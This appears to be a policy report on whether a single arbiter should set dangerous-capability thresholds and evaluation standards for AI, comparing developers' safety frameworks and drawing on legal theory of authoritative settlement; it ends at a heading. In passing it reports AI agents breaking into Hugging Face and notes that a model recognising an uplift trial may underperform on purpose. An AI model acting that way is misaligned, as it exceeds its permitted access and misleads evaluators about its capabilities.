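# Whether one authoritative body should settle dangerous-capability thresholds and evaluation standards for AI

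## What has to be decided, and who decides it now

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them, usually before release, for abilities that could help someone do great harm, such as breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. A few governments run similar tests. The decision to release a model, release it with extra protections or hold it back depends on the results. Developers and governments disagree about how much ability is too much and how to measure it, and nobody can now settle such a disagreement for all of them. Whether somebody should be able to is a question about institutions as much as about AI. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power faced similar questions long ago and had to set limits that other reasonable people would have set differently.

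### Evaluations and thresholds

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what a model can do, or can help a person do, in a field where the ability could cause severe harm. Testers may ask the model written questions or instruct it to break into a practice computer network. They may also give two groups of people the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. This last design measures uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's performance on a harmful task compared with the tools they would otherwise have. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists the fields that developers mostly test: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously.

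The result of an evaluation depends on how testers set it up and score it. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves), gave an example to the Associated Press for *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). A grader who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight may pass an agent that made a huge mistake on the way. An evaluation standard is an agreed procedure that fixes in advance the tasks, the tools the model may use, the effort testers put into drawing out its best performance, the scoring and the margin of error.

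A test result means little until someone has said what result would be alarming. The two main ways to do this are capability thresholds and risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards or halt. A risk threshold is the highest level of expected harm that whoever sets it will tolerate. Older industries routinely use risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

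Lawmakers have also used a cruder measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Koessler and colleagues accept such a threshold as a first filter because regulators can check it early and easily, but they think computation is too poor a proxy for danger to be used for deciding whether a model may be released.

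Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds. Risk thresholds refer to the harm itself, put cyberattacks and pathogens on one scale, and commit a company before it has a finished model and a strong motive to find the risk acceptable. But nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably, and a company that must stay under a number has a strong incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then deciding mainly by the capability thresholds. They add that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to say how much risk is acceptable. A company may know more about its model than any official does and still have no standing to decide how much danger other people should bear.

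Developers link thresholds to safeguards in safety frameworks, which are published policies on what they will do when a model reaches a given capability. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes two components common to the early versions. The company states in advance which capabilities would make it too dangerous to continue without further protection, and it commits to adding that protection when a model reaches them, or to stopping if the protection looks insufficient.

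These policies spread through the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit of 2024. Each promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, with thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Each company could set its own thresholds and define them by capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model. Seventeen Chinese developers made comparable voluntary commitments soon afterwards.

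Pistillo collects complaints that the thresholds are too loosely worded to trigger anything, citing the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" in OpenAI's 2023 framework, which observers could reasonably interpret differently. The British government had recommended thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. If developers achieved that, disputes about particular models would largely disappear, but disputes about where to set the thresholds would remain.

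### One model, from test result to release

Suppose a developer has trained a model called Heron. The model, the developer and the numbers are invented, and real risk models have many more steps.

The developer starts from a risk threshold. Heron may add no more than 0.01 successful biological attacks a year in expectation, or one a century. To turn this into something testable the developer needs a risk model, meaning an account of the path from a capability to a harm. It guesses that five people a year would attempt an attack with Heron's help, that each would have to get through one difficult laboratory step, and that one in a hundred of those who got through it would go on to succeed. If Heron raises the share of people who complete the step by *u*, then

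added attacks per year = 5 × *u* × 0.01.

Setting the left side at 0.01 gives *u* = 0.20, so the capability threshold is an uplift of 20 percentage points on the laboratory step. Under the framework, a model at or above this threshold needs a filter against dangerous biology requests and tighter security before release.

To test Heron, the developer recruits 200 novices and has them all attempt a harmless version of the step. Half are given Heron, and the other half have only an internet search. Twenty-seven of the 100 novices with Heron complete the task, compared with 10 of the 100 without it, so the measured uplift is 17 percentage points. This is below the threshold, and the product team wants to release Heron on Monday.

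The safety team objects that, with samples of this size, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6.5 to 27.5 points, so the data are compatible with a true uplift above 20. The framework did not specify whether to compare the threshold with the best estimate or the upper end of the interval. An outside evaluator adds that the novices had an hour of practice with Heron and that a determined attacker would spend weeks. Someone else doubts the figure of five attempts a year. If the true number is ten, the threshold drops to 10 points and Heron exceeds it even on the best estimate.

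In the end, the chief executive decides to release Heron with the filter but without the extra security, a compromise that isn't in the framework. Nobody in the story has been dishonest or careless. They disagreed on several points, and someone had to settle each one.

### Five jobs

An arbiter could close some of these points and leave others open. It helps to separate five jobs:

1. Setting the level: choosing 20 points of uplift, or the tolerable risk behind it.
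2. Setting the test: choosing the laboratory step, the hour of practice, the sample size and the treatment of the margin of error.
3. Making the finding: ruling that Heron does or does not cross the level.
4. Ordering the consequence: requiring the filter, delaying the release or forbidding it.
5. Hearing appeals: reconsidering any of these rulings when a developer, or a member of the public, contests it.

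Institutions often split these jobs. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models and reports what it finds. *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* (2024), by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, recounts that the institute stressed early on that it would not designate any system as safe or take responsibility for a release decision. It gathered evidence and left others to judge whether a system was safe and decide what to do about it.

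The reverse also happens. In 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the government's technical evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. The department's own testing centre was only peripherally involved, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026).

British MPs have proposed dividing these decisions among ministers, AISI and a new regulator. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's safeguards in *Guardrails for growth*, with separate headings for the definition of acceptable risk, the verification of safety claims and the power to stop a release. Under the committee's scheme, summarised by the Society for Computers & Law in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* (2026), ministers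 would decide which risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply technical evidence. The new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the limits, with power to pause training and to delay or prohibit deployment. The committee also wants firms and the public to know what right of challenge they have.

The scheme is appealing because it gives the value judgement to politicians and the measurement to scientists, but the level and the test are hard to separate fully. A minister may fix Heron's threshold at 20 points, but whoever decides that the novices get one hour of practice rather than forty has considerable control over whether any model reaches 20. If a body sets the level but has no say over the test, its ruling could have little effect. The finding is easier to delegate, because once the level and the test are precise, several laboratories could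 apply them and should get similar answers.

### Who holds the jobs in December 2026

AI developers mostly set the thresholds and evaluation standards themselves. Safety thresholds differ between companies, and each company judges its own models, according to evidence given to MPs and summarised by the Society for Computers & Law. Outside firms also evaluate models, but the largest companies can limit those firms' access and do without their evaluations, as the Associated Press noted.

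The American testing centre, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name probably changed because of an executive order of 29 September that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence". Space.com reported in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (2026) that the order keeps the government's old definition, so the new term marks no new class of system. NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, says in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* (2026) that the centre's job is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and help industry write voluntary standards. Transformer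 observed in the middle of the year that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August and had still not published it in September.

AISI has more money, staff and influence inside its own government than its American counterpart, but no more legal power. It is a research organisation within a government department, run by de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on the laboratories' goodwill. The prime minister has since asked companies to work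 with the institute on new standards, and 10 Downing Street announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. The announcement describes these as standards for discussion.

Two kinds of public authority can bind developers directly. The European Commission enforces the AI Act, which requires providers of the largest models to evaluate them and mitigate systemic risks. Some American states, including California, have also passed AI laws.

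| Body | What it decides | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The level, the test, the finding and usually the consequence, each for its own models | Compliance with whatever a government does impose |
| CAISSI (United States) | Which tests it runs itself, under voluntary agreements | Binding levels, and any consequence |
| AISI (United Kingdom) | Which tests it runs on the models that companies share | Binding levels, and every release decision |
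| European Commission | Whether a provider has met its duties under the AI Act; it can fine providers and seek a model's restriction or withdrawal | Capability thresholds and tests, which providers largely propose |
| US states | In California, whether a large developer has published a safety framework and kept to it | The thresholds and tests inside that framework |

The table leaves out appeals because there are few ways to appeal. Courts can review what a public authority does to a company, but a citizen who thinks Heron's threshold should have been 10 points has no obvious way to challenge it.

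### What would count as a single body

The question is whether one body should set, for a given dangerous capability, both the level that triggers safeguards and the evaluation standard used to measure it, with developers and governments treating its rulings as final even when they think them wrong. In this report, an "arbiter" is a body with that authority. An arbiter might also make findings about particular models and order consequences, and these added powers would make the case for it stronger or weaker. But a body that did not set both the level and the standard would not settle the dispute that developers and governments have.

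An arbiter is "single" if it has the final say, however many others do the work. A regulator that hires ten outside laboratories is still a single arbiter if it decides which test they use and what score matters. It remains one even if a court can strike down its rulings for unfair procedure or for exceeding its legal powers, as long as the court does not substitute its own threshold. The British scheme would qualify only if either the minister or the regulator could settle disputes about both the test and the threshold. A network of national institutes that publishes joint advice would not qualify, because each member can depart from that advice.

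In an intermediate arrangement, one body might have the final say on a common floor, meaning a minimum threshold and test, while each developer or country stays free to be stricter. A developer that wanted to release Heron would be bound by the 20-point threshold, but a country could still apply a stricter threshold of 10 points within its own borders.

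## How far developers' thresholds differ

Most published safety frameworks have the same parts. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that nine contain capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, eight set conditions for halting development, nine specify how often the developer will test, and all twelve include some form of accountability. These counts cover the frameworks as they stood in late 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its own. They also don't measure whether a model that crosses one company's threshold would cross another's.

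In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to work out how far Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's thresholds differ by comparing their wording and converting it into common units. They want the companies to accept a common floor. Their method gives a provisional floor for cyberattack, a floor for automated AI research that they consider usable now, and none for biology.

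### The wording on cyberattack

Such comparisons go out of date quickly. Anterola and colleagues quoted version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, although the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) had reached version 3.1 in April. They relied on versions 3.0 to 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, although the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4, apparently still the latest, twelve days before they published. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A month later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the framework was on the way, but OpenAI does not seem to have published it yet.

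| Developer and version | Cyber threshold | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" (version 2, April 2025) | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | What the model can do |
| OpenAI, "Critical" (same version) | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal | What the model can do |
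| Google DeepMind (version 3.0, September 2025) | The model gives enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | How much harm would follow, compared with a world without generative AI |
| Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | None | |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but put off setting a threshold because the right level was not yet clear. Version 3.0 dropped the category without setting one. Anthropic still tests its models for cyber ability, but it is not obliged to act on the results.

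OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe roughly the same danger, but a model can meet OpenAI's High level and stay below Google DeepMind's threshold. Suppose a model can break into a reasonably well-defended company network by itself, but each attempt costs more than hiring a criminal to do it. The model meets OpenAI's High level because it can automate a whole attack. Few attackers would switch to it, so expected harm would hardly rise and the model would stay below Google DeepMind's threshold. The companies could not remove this difference by adjusting a number, because OpenAI is measuring what the model can do and Google DeepMind is measuring how much it would increase expected harm.

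In *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Ayobami (2025) warned that one laboratory might halt a model while another released an equivalent one as safe. Something close to this happened in April 2026. AISI uses a simulated company network that an attacker must take over in 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classified it as High, added safeguards and set up a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed them in six of ten attempts (an earlier AISI report had said three). Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Anthropic could still take precautions, and its policy allows it to hold back a model in circumstances the policy does not list, but outsiders had no commitment to hold it to.

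Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave this as one reason OpenAI was strengthening its monitoring and containment during training. Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have had no published level for the same model.

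### Turning capability into expected harm

To put the two kinds of threshold on one scale, Anterola and colleagues convert capability into money lost. They divide cybercrime into ten pathways, each a type of attack by a type of attacker, from bulk phishing to sabotage by states. For each pathway,

expected harm per year = attempts × probability of success × harm per success.

The calculation sums the harm the AI model adds on each pathway, then multiplies the total by a factor for how the model is released. The factor is 1 for a public API, which lets people use the model while it stays on the developer's servers. It is 2 for open weights, because anyone can download the model and strip out its safety measures.

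Take ransomware attacks on large companies. Every number in this example is a value that Anterola and colleagues assumed to illustrate the method. Without AI, criminals make 50,000 attempts a year, half of them succeed, and each success does $4 million of damage, for a total of $100 billion. A model as capable as Mythos Preview adds a tenth as many attempts again, or 5,000, and 60 per cent of these succeed, a rate that comes from the model's six completions in ten. On a public API the added harm is

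5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

| Release condition | Factor for this pathway | Added harm, this pathway | Added harm, all ten pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $24 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $12 billion | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted customers only | 0.009 | $0.11 billion | $0.32 billion |
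| Use inside the company only | about 0 | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare the totals with $1 billion, the figure California's and New York's AI laws use to define catastrophic risk. The comparison is rough because California's figure refers to damage from a single incident, while their totals cover a year of mostly small crimes. On these assumptions, the same model's total is far above $1 billion on a public API and below it if only vetted customers can use it. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access to bring the total below $1 billion.

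These estimates are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the success rate by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack, and got 8.4 per cent instead of 60 per cent. With that figure, the $12 billion falls to about $1.7 billion. But $12 billion may also be too low, because it covers only the extra attempts. If existing criminals used the model too, and their success rate rose from 50 to 60 per cent, this pathway alone would add another $20 billion.

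The other inputs are no better supported. Anterola and colleagues chose values for the ten pathways that would add up to $500 billion, to match an outside estimate of global cybercrime. That estimate's 90 per cent interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They cite no source for the release factors. Nearly three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, fraud and other high-volume crime, where defenders also use AI, but the calculation does not account for defence.

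The only numerical result they defend firmly is that public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion a year. This holds across the whole range of baselines, but it can fail if several other assumptions also lower the estimate. With a $100 billion baseline, a success rate of 8.4 per cent on the two pathways that use the 60 per cent figure, and defences that cancel all the high-volume crime, the total is roughly $0.55 billion. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could each choose defensible values that supported its own threshold. The method is useful because it would show which values they disagreed about, but somebody would still have to choose them.

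Anterola and colleagues avoid some of this by basing their proposed cyber floor on the AISI test alone. A model would cross the floor if it completed the 32-step attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) and a number of trials chosen in advance. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have crossed it.

To prevent one lucky run from deciding the matter, they require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to be above zero. But the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once, so the requirement does not prevent this. A model that succeeds one time in twenty would have a 40 per cent chance of meeting the requirement in ten trials and would be almost certain to meet it in a hundred, so whoever picks the number of trials sets much of the threshold.

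### Biology: similar words, missing evidence

The companies' wording on biology is much closer. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, compared six members' thresholds in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) and found that they differ only slightly. The shared idea is that a model crosses the threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them.

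Developers agree less than they appear to. The Forum concedes that nobody has defined "significant". Developers also used different baselines. In May 2025, OpenAI measured a model's help against the tools of 2021 and Anthropic against the online resources of 2023, while Amazon and Meta used whatever was publicly available at the time. With a moving baseline, each new model may seem to add little even while attackers' abilities grow. A fixed baseline avoids that problem but becomes less realistic over time.

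Anterola and colleagues recount that Anthropic, in its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, admitted it was hard to be confident whether a model passed even the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic added that many models already gave "significant help" if the upper threshold was read literally. The following month, it rewrote the upper threshold, which now applies to a model that could replace the few specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

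Companies have handled the uncertainty in different ways. OpenAI and Anthropic have applied the safeguards for their lower thresholds as a precaution, without firm evidence that a model had crossed them. Google DeepMind decided in November 2025 that its Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the equivalent level. Without a common test, outsiders cannot tell whether Gemini was less capable or Google DeepMind was less cautious.

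Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the expected-harm calculation to biology but stopped before they reached a number. Cybercrime happens every day, so analysts can check their estimates against records of real attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that analysts have almost nothing against which to check estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm. The calculation also requires a test that covers the whole course of an attack, has been confirmed by independent groups and is one on which current models don't already score near the maximum. No existing test meets all three requirements. Models do very well on tests of written knowledge, but those tests don't measure the practical obstacles that have probably protected people so far.

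Anthropic's uplift trials come closest to what is needed. Anthropic set its trigger in advance at 2 times, roughly meaning that people with the model would score twice as high as people without it. According to Anterola and colleagues, the result was 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Claude Opus 4.5. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful and made more critical errors. The trials were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so the differences between 1.97 and 2, and between 1.97 and 1.82, may be due to chance. A model that recognises a trial may also perform below its ability, and nobody outside the company can repeat the trials.

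Anterola and colleagues describe only what a biological floor should look like. That floor would depend on expert estimates of how much a model helps with the practical obstacles, and experts have not yet produced those estimates in a form that several companies accept. An arbiter appointed now could impose a number, but it would have no better evidence than the companies.

### Automated AI research

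Automated AI research could speed up every other risk, so Anterola and colleagues measure how fast AI is improving rather than trace a path to a particular harm. OpenAI's threshold is a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress, measured over a year, if automation is plausibly a large part of the cause. Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

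The first two thresholds match if they are measured by extra progress. If a normal year's progress is *r*, twice the normal rate for a year adds 2*r* − *r* = *r*, and five times the normal rate for three months adds (5*r* − *r*) × 3/12, which is also *r*. Google DeepMind's wording is vague enough to fit either. Anterola and colleagues propose a common floor of a company's models improving at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months.

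Anterola and colleagues measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rose by 16 points in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, or about 43.6 points a year. It had risen by about 16.4 points a year between two earlier Claude models, from 2024 and early 2025. The later rate is 2.66 times the earlier one, so Mythos Preview did not cross the floor. The scores are Anthropic's own, from a version of the index that is not directly comparable with Epoch's, and Anterola and colleagues read them off the company's published document with some loss of precision.

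They consider this floor achievable now, which seems optimistic. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds match only if the acceleration lasts exactly as long as each assumes. A company that improved at 2.66 times the trend for a full year would more than double its rate of progress, as Anthropic's threshold requires, but would never cross the floor, however long it continued. The index also cannot show whether the acceleration came from automation or from buying more computers. It records gains made before the newest model could help with research, so any warning would come late.

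Anthropic has since changed its threshold again. In version 3.4, progress must be double both the rate the company would have expected and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. A model also qualifies if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, even without measured acceleration. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

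### Pressure to match the weakest threshold

Anterola and colleagues believe that these differences are harmful. If one company adopts a weaker threshold, or one that outsiders cannot check, its competitors face pressure to match it. A common minimum standard would relieve that pressure once somebody could enforce it, which nobody can do now. California's law, for example, only holds a developer to its own framework.

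The best evidence of such pressure is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recalls in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that unconditional pledge, explaining in the current version that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

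Anthropic now commits to delay in two main cases. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their protections. It says it would still consider pausing in other cases.

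Anthropic weakened a safety commitment and named competition as the reason. But it also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it acted on a forecast, not in response to a particular competitor lowering a threshold. A sceptic could add that a company would be tempted to drop a burdensome commitment anyway, and that competition is a respectable reason to give.

Other companies have also allowed themselves similar flexibility. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to the news report *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Ayobami had already found a similar clause in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind has not gone so far, but it notes that its framework will protect society only if all relevant organisations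 provide similar protection. The companies therefore take one another into account when they write these policies, though Anterola and colleagues give no example of a company lowering a threshold to match a competitor's.

However, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. No common minimum standard required it to do so. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better protections if it could adopt them at similar cost, so competition may sometimes raise standards.

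Anthropic recommends that third parties govern all the leading developers and decide which of their arguments for safety are adequate. In the meantime, it says it cannot commit to following its own recommendations for the industry if other developers do not.

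## The argument that settling a question matters more than settling it correctly

If AI had an arbiter, a company or government that lost a dispute about a threshold would have to follow a ruling it believed to be wrong. Lawyers have long argued about why anyone should obey such a ruling, mostly when writing about courts. One answer is that people often need a question settled more than they need the best answer to it.

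### Brandeis's maxim and its limits

Justice Louis Brandeis gave this idea its classic wording in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Burnet v. Coronado Oil & Gas Co.* (1932). Oklahoma had leased land to an oil company and put its share of the proceeds into a fund for public schools. The federal government taxed the company's profits, and the company argued that this amounted to taxing the state. The majority agreed, mainly because the Court had decided a similar case that way ten years earlier. Brandeis thought the earlier decision was wrong and wanted the Court to overrule it.

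Brandeis accepted that courts should usually follow their past decisions. In most matters, he wrote, it is more important that a rule of law "be settled than that it be settled right". But he added that this holds for serious errors "provided correction can be had by legislation". If a court misreads a statute, the legislature can rewrite it. Amending the Constitution is so hard that the Supreme Court had often overruled its own constitutional decisions instead. Brandeis counted only two amendments passed to undo a ruling, and one took eighteen years of agitation. In England, where Parliament could promptly correct any judicial error, the highest court followed its precedents strictly.

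Brandeis also thought that many constitutional disputes were really about facts. Everyone in the Oklahoma case accepted that the federal government may not substantially interfere with a state's functions, but they disagreed about whether this tax did so in practice. A court's answer to such a question should bind the parties even if it is plainly wrong, but it should carry less weight in later cases than a ruling on a pure point of law. The court may have had poor evidence, conditions may have changed since, or the judges may have relied on economic views that people have abandoned.

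### Why obey a mistaken ruling?

Two American legal scholars, Alexander and Schauer (1997), in *On Extrajudicial Constitutional Interpretation*, built a full argument on the value of settlement. They were defending the Supreme Court's claim in *Cooper v. Aaron*, a 1958 case about state officials who resisted school desegregation, that its interpretations of the Constitution bind every official in the country. Most scholars who wrote about the question rejected that claim. The argument runs roughly as follows:

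1. People disagree about what morality and good policy require, and they will go on disagreeing.
2. If everyone acts on their own view, the costs are high. Some people will be wrong, some will come into conflict, and all of them will spend time and money deciding each matter afresh.
3. An authoritative rule reduces these costs, but only if people follow it even when they think it mistaken.
4. People therefore have a reason to follow the rule whatever it says.
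5. The same reason applies to an interpretation of the rule. Anyone who should obey a constitution despite thinking parts of it mistaken should, on the same ground, obey a mistaken reading of it.
6. Several bodies with equal authority to interpret the law would in effect produce several laws, so one body must have the final say.
7. The Supreme Court is the body best suited to have it.

The fourth step introduces what philosophers call a content-independent reason, a reason to follow a rule because it is the rule. Someone can follow a rule for this reason while openly disagreeing with it. Replying to their critics in *Defending Judicial Supremacy*, Alexander and Schauer (2000) gave the example of a driver who keeps to 55 miles per hour while loudly condemning any limit below 70. They illustrated the fifth step with Bill Clinton, then president, arguing that if he accepted the constitutional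 bar on a third term, whatever he thought of it, he should also refuse to sign a bill that plainly contradicted a recent Supreme Court ruling.

The third step depends on a comparison. Alexander and Schauer explain that the reason to follow a rule usually comes from the balance of errors over time: the errors people make by treating the rule as conclusive, against the errors the same people would make by judging each case for themselves. With the other costs included, settlement is worthwhile when

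harm from the arbiter's errors < harm from everyone's own errors + cost of conflict and repeated decisions.

They do not write the argument as a formula, but the formula shows that the arbiter need not be wiser than the people who obey it. If the arbiter makes as many harmful mistakes as those people would, settlement is still better because of the last term.

Alexander and Schauer quote Brandeis's maxim without the proviso and apply it to constitutional rulings, which he had excepted from it. But the two positions are compatible, because Brandeis was discussing when the Court should follow its own past rulings, while Alexander and Schauer are mainly discussing when other officials should follow the Court. They tentatively favour letting the Court overrule a constitutional precedent only if the precedent is both a misreading and harmful.

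### Raz's test

The philosopher Joseph Raz, whom Alexander and Schauer cite, proposed a test of legitimate authority that looks similar. An authority is legitimate for a person if following its directives would help them act on the reasons they already have better than using their own judgment would. A novice who wants to avoid poisoning does better to follow an expert's guide to wild mushrooms than to guess, but another expert might not do better by following it.

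When an authority passes the test, its directive replaces the person's own weighing of reasons. In *The Unruliness of Rules*, Alces (2003) finds the same idea in a book by Alexander and the legal scholar Emily Sherwin, who write that rules "supplant the reasons upon which they are based". Alexander and Sherwin also discuss a society imagined by the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, which has rules but no procedure for settling doubts about them. They think all of its troubles come from the lack of authoritative settlement.

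Raz's test applies person by person, so the same body can have authority over one person and none over another. Someone who judges a subject better than the authority may owe it no deference on that subject. Alexander and Schauer take the position of someone designing an institution, who cares about the total effect across everyone. They can therefore defend punishing a person who broke a mistaken rule for good reasons. Too many people who believe they have such reasons are wrong, and the designer cannot reliably tell in advance who is right.

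### Objections and replies

Dred Scott is the obvious hard case for Alexander and Schauer's argument. In 1857, the Supreme Court held that Black people could not be citizens and that Congress could not restrict slavery in the way it had. Abraham Lincoln refused to treat the ruling as binding on everyone, which seems wrong by their argument. They answered in 1997 that refusing to follow a ruling is a wrong, but that following it may sometimes be a greater one.

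In *Ducking Dred Scott*, Sherwin agreed that officials should obey the Court but objected that this answer conceded too much. If officials may set a ruling aside whenever their reasons are strong enough, it becomes one consideration among several and can't provide the stability that justified having it. Alexander and Schauer replied that what an authority should demand can differ from what its subjects should do. The Court was right to demand absolute obedience, but Lincoln could still be morally right to refuse, because nobody can hand over their moral judgement entirely. This removes the contradiction but doesn't answer Sherwin's practical worry. If people disobey when they think the stakes are high enough, the disputes with the highest stakes will stay open.

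Other critics doubted that courts settle disputes at all. According to Alexander and Schauer, Devins and Fisher argued in *Judicial Exclusivity and Political Instability* (1998) that give and take between the Court, Congress and the president produces better constitutional decisions in the long run, and therefore more political stability. Alexander and Schauer admitted that they had not done the research needed to refute this, but pointed out that the public had accepted rulings it strongly disliked, including those that struck down New Deal laws in the 1930s and the later ban on organised school prayer.

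Those examples are weaker than they look. *A Wonderful Professional Relationship Surpassed Only by a Personal One* (Alexander, 2026), an essay on Alexander's work with the late Schauer, lists Franklin Roosevelt among those who rejected the principle that the Court's rulings bind other officials. Roosevelt was president when the Court struck those laws down. Public acceptance also doesn't guarantee that a question will stay closed. Brandeis mentioned a tax ruling that the Court cited with approval fifteen times in twenty-seven years before overruling it.

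Robert Nagel, another critic, complained that the Court changes its doctrine too often to be a source of stability. Alexander and Schauer answered with a comparison to electric current. A supply that constantly varies between 108 and 112 volts is steadier for most purposes than one that stays within a tenth of a volt of 110 for six days and reaches 62 or 154 on the seventh. They suspected that the Court changes often but within a narrow range, and that Congress and the president would vary more widely. They also cited the justices' life terms, the practice of following precedent, the duty to give reasons and the Court's inability to choose its own agenda. The claim about the agenda is hard to reconcile with their report on the next page that, in one year, the Court took 94 cases for full consideration and turned away 7,015.

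Peabody (1999), in *Nonjudicial Constitutional Interpretation, Authoritative Settlement, and a New Agenda for Research*, accepted that settlement matters but thought that Alexander and Schauer let it override every other value, such as flexibility in a changing world. They replied that law has the special job of settling things and other institutions can look after other values, just as a car's brakes are not designed to maximise its speed. Peabody also observed that officials cannot do their jobs without interpreting the Constitution. A senator voting on a nominee needs some view of what the duty to give "advice and consent" involves, whether or not a court has ruled on it.

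Alexander and Schauer made two concessions that matter more for AI than any of these replies. In 1997 they allowed that a sufficiently bad settlement might be worse than none, in which case the left side of the comparison above exceeds the right. In 2000 they withdrew their claim that the argument was "neither empirical nor historical". They now said that whether one institution settles disputes better than another depends on evidence, which neither they nor their critics had collected. Alexander wrote in 2026 that the issues remained unresolved and that he did not think anyone could resolve them.

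### What carries over to AI thresholds

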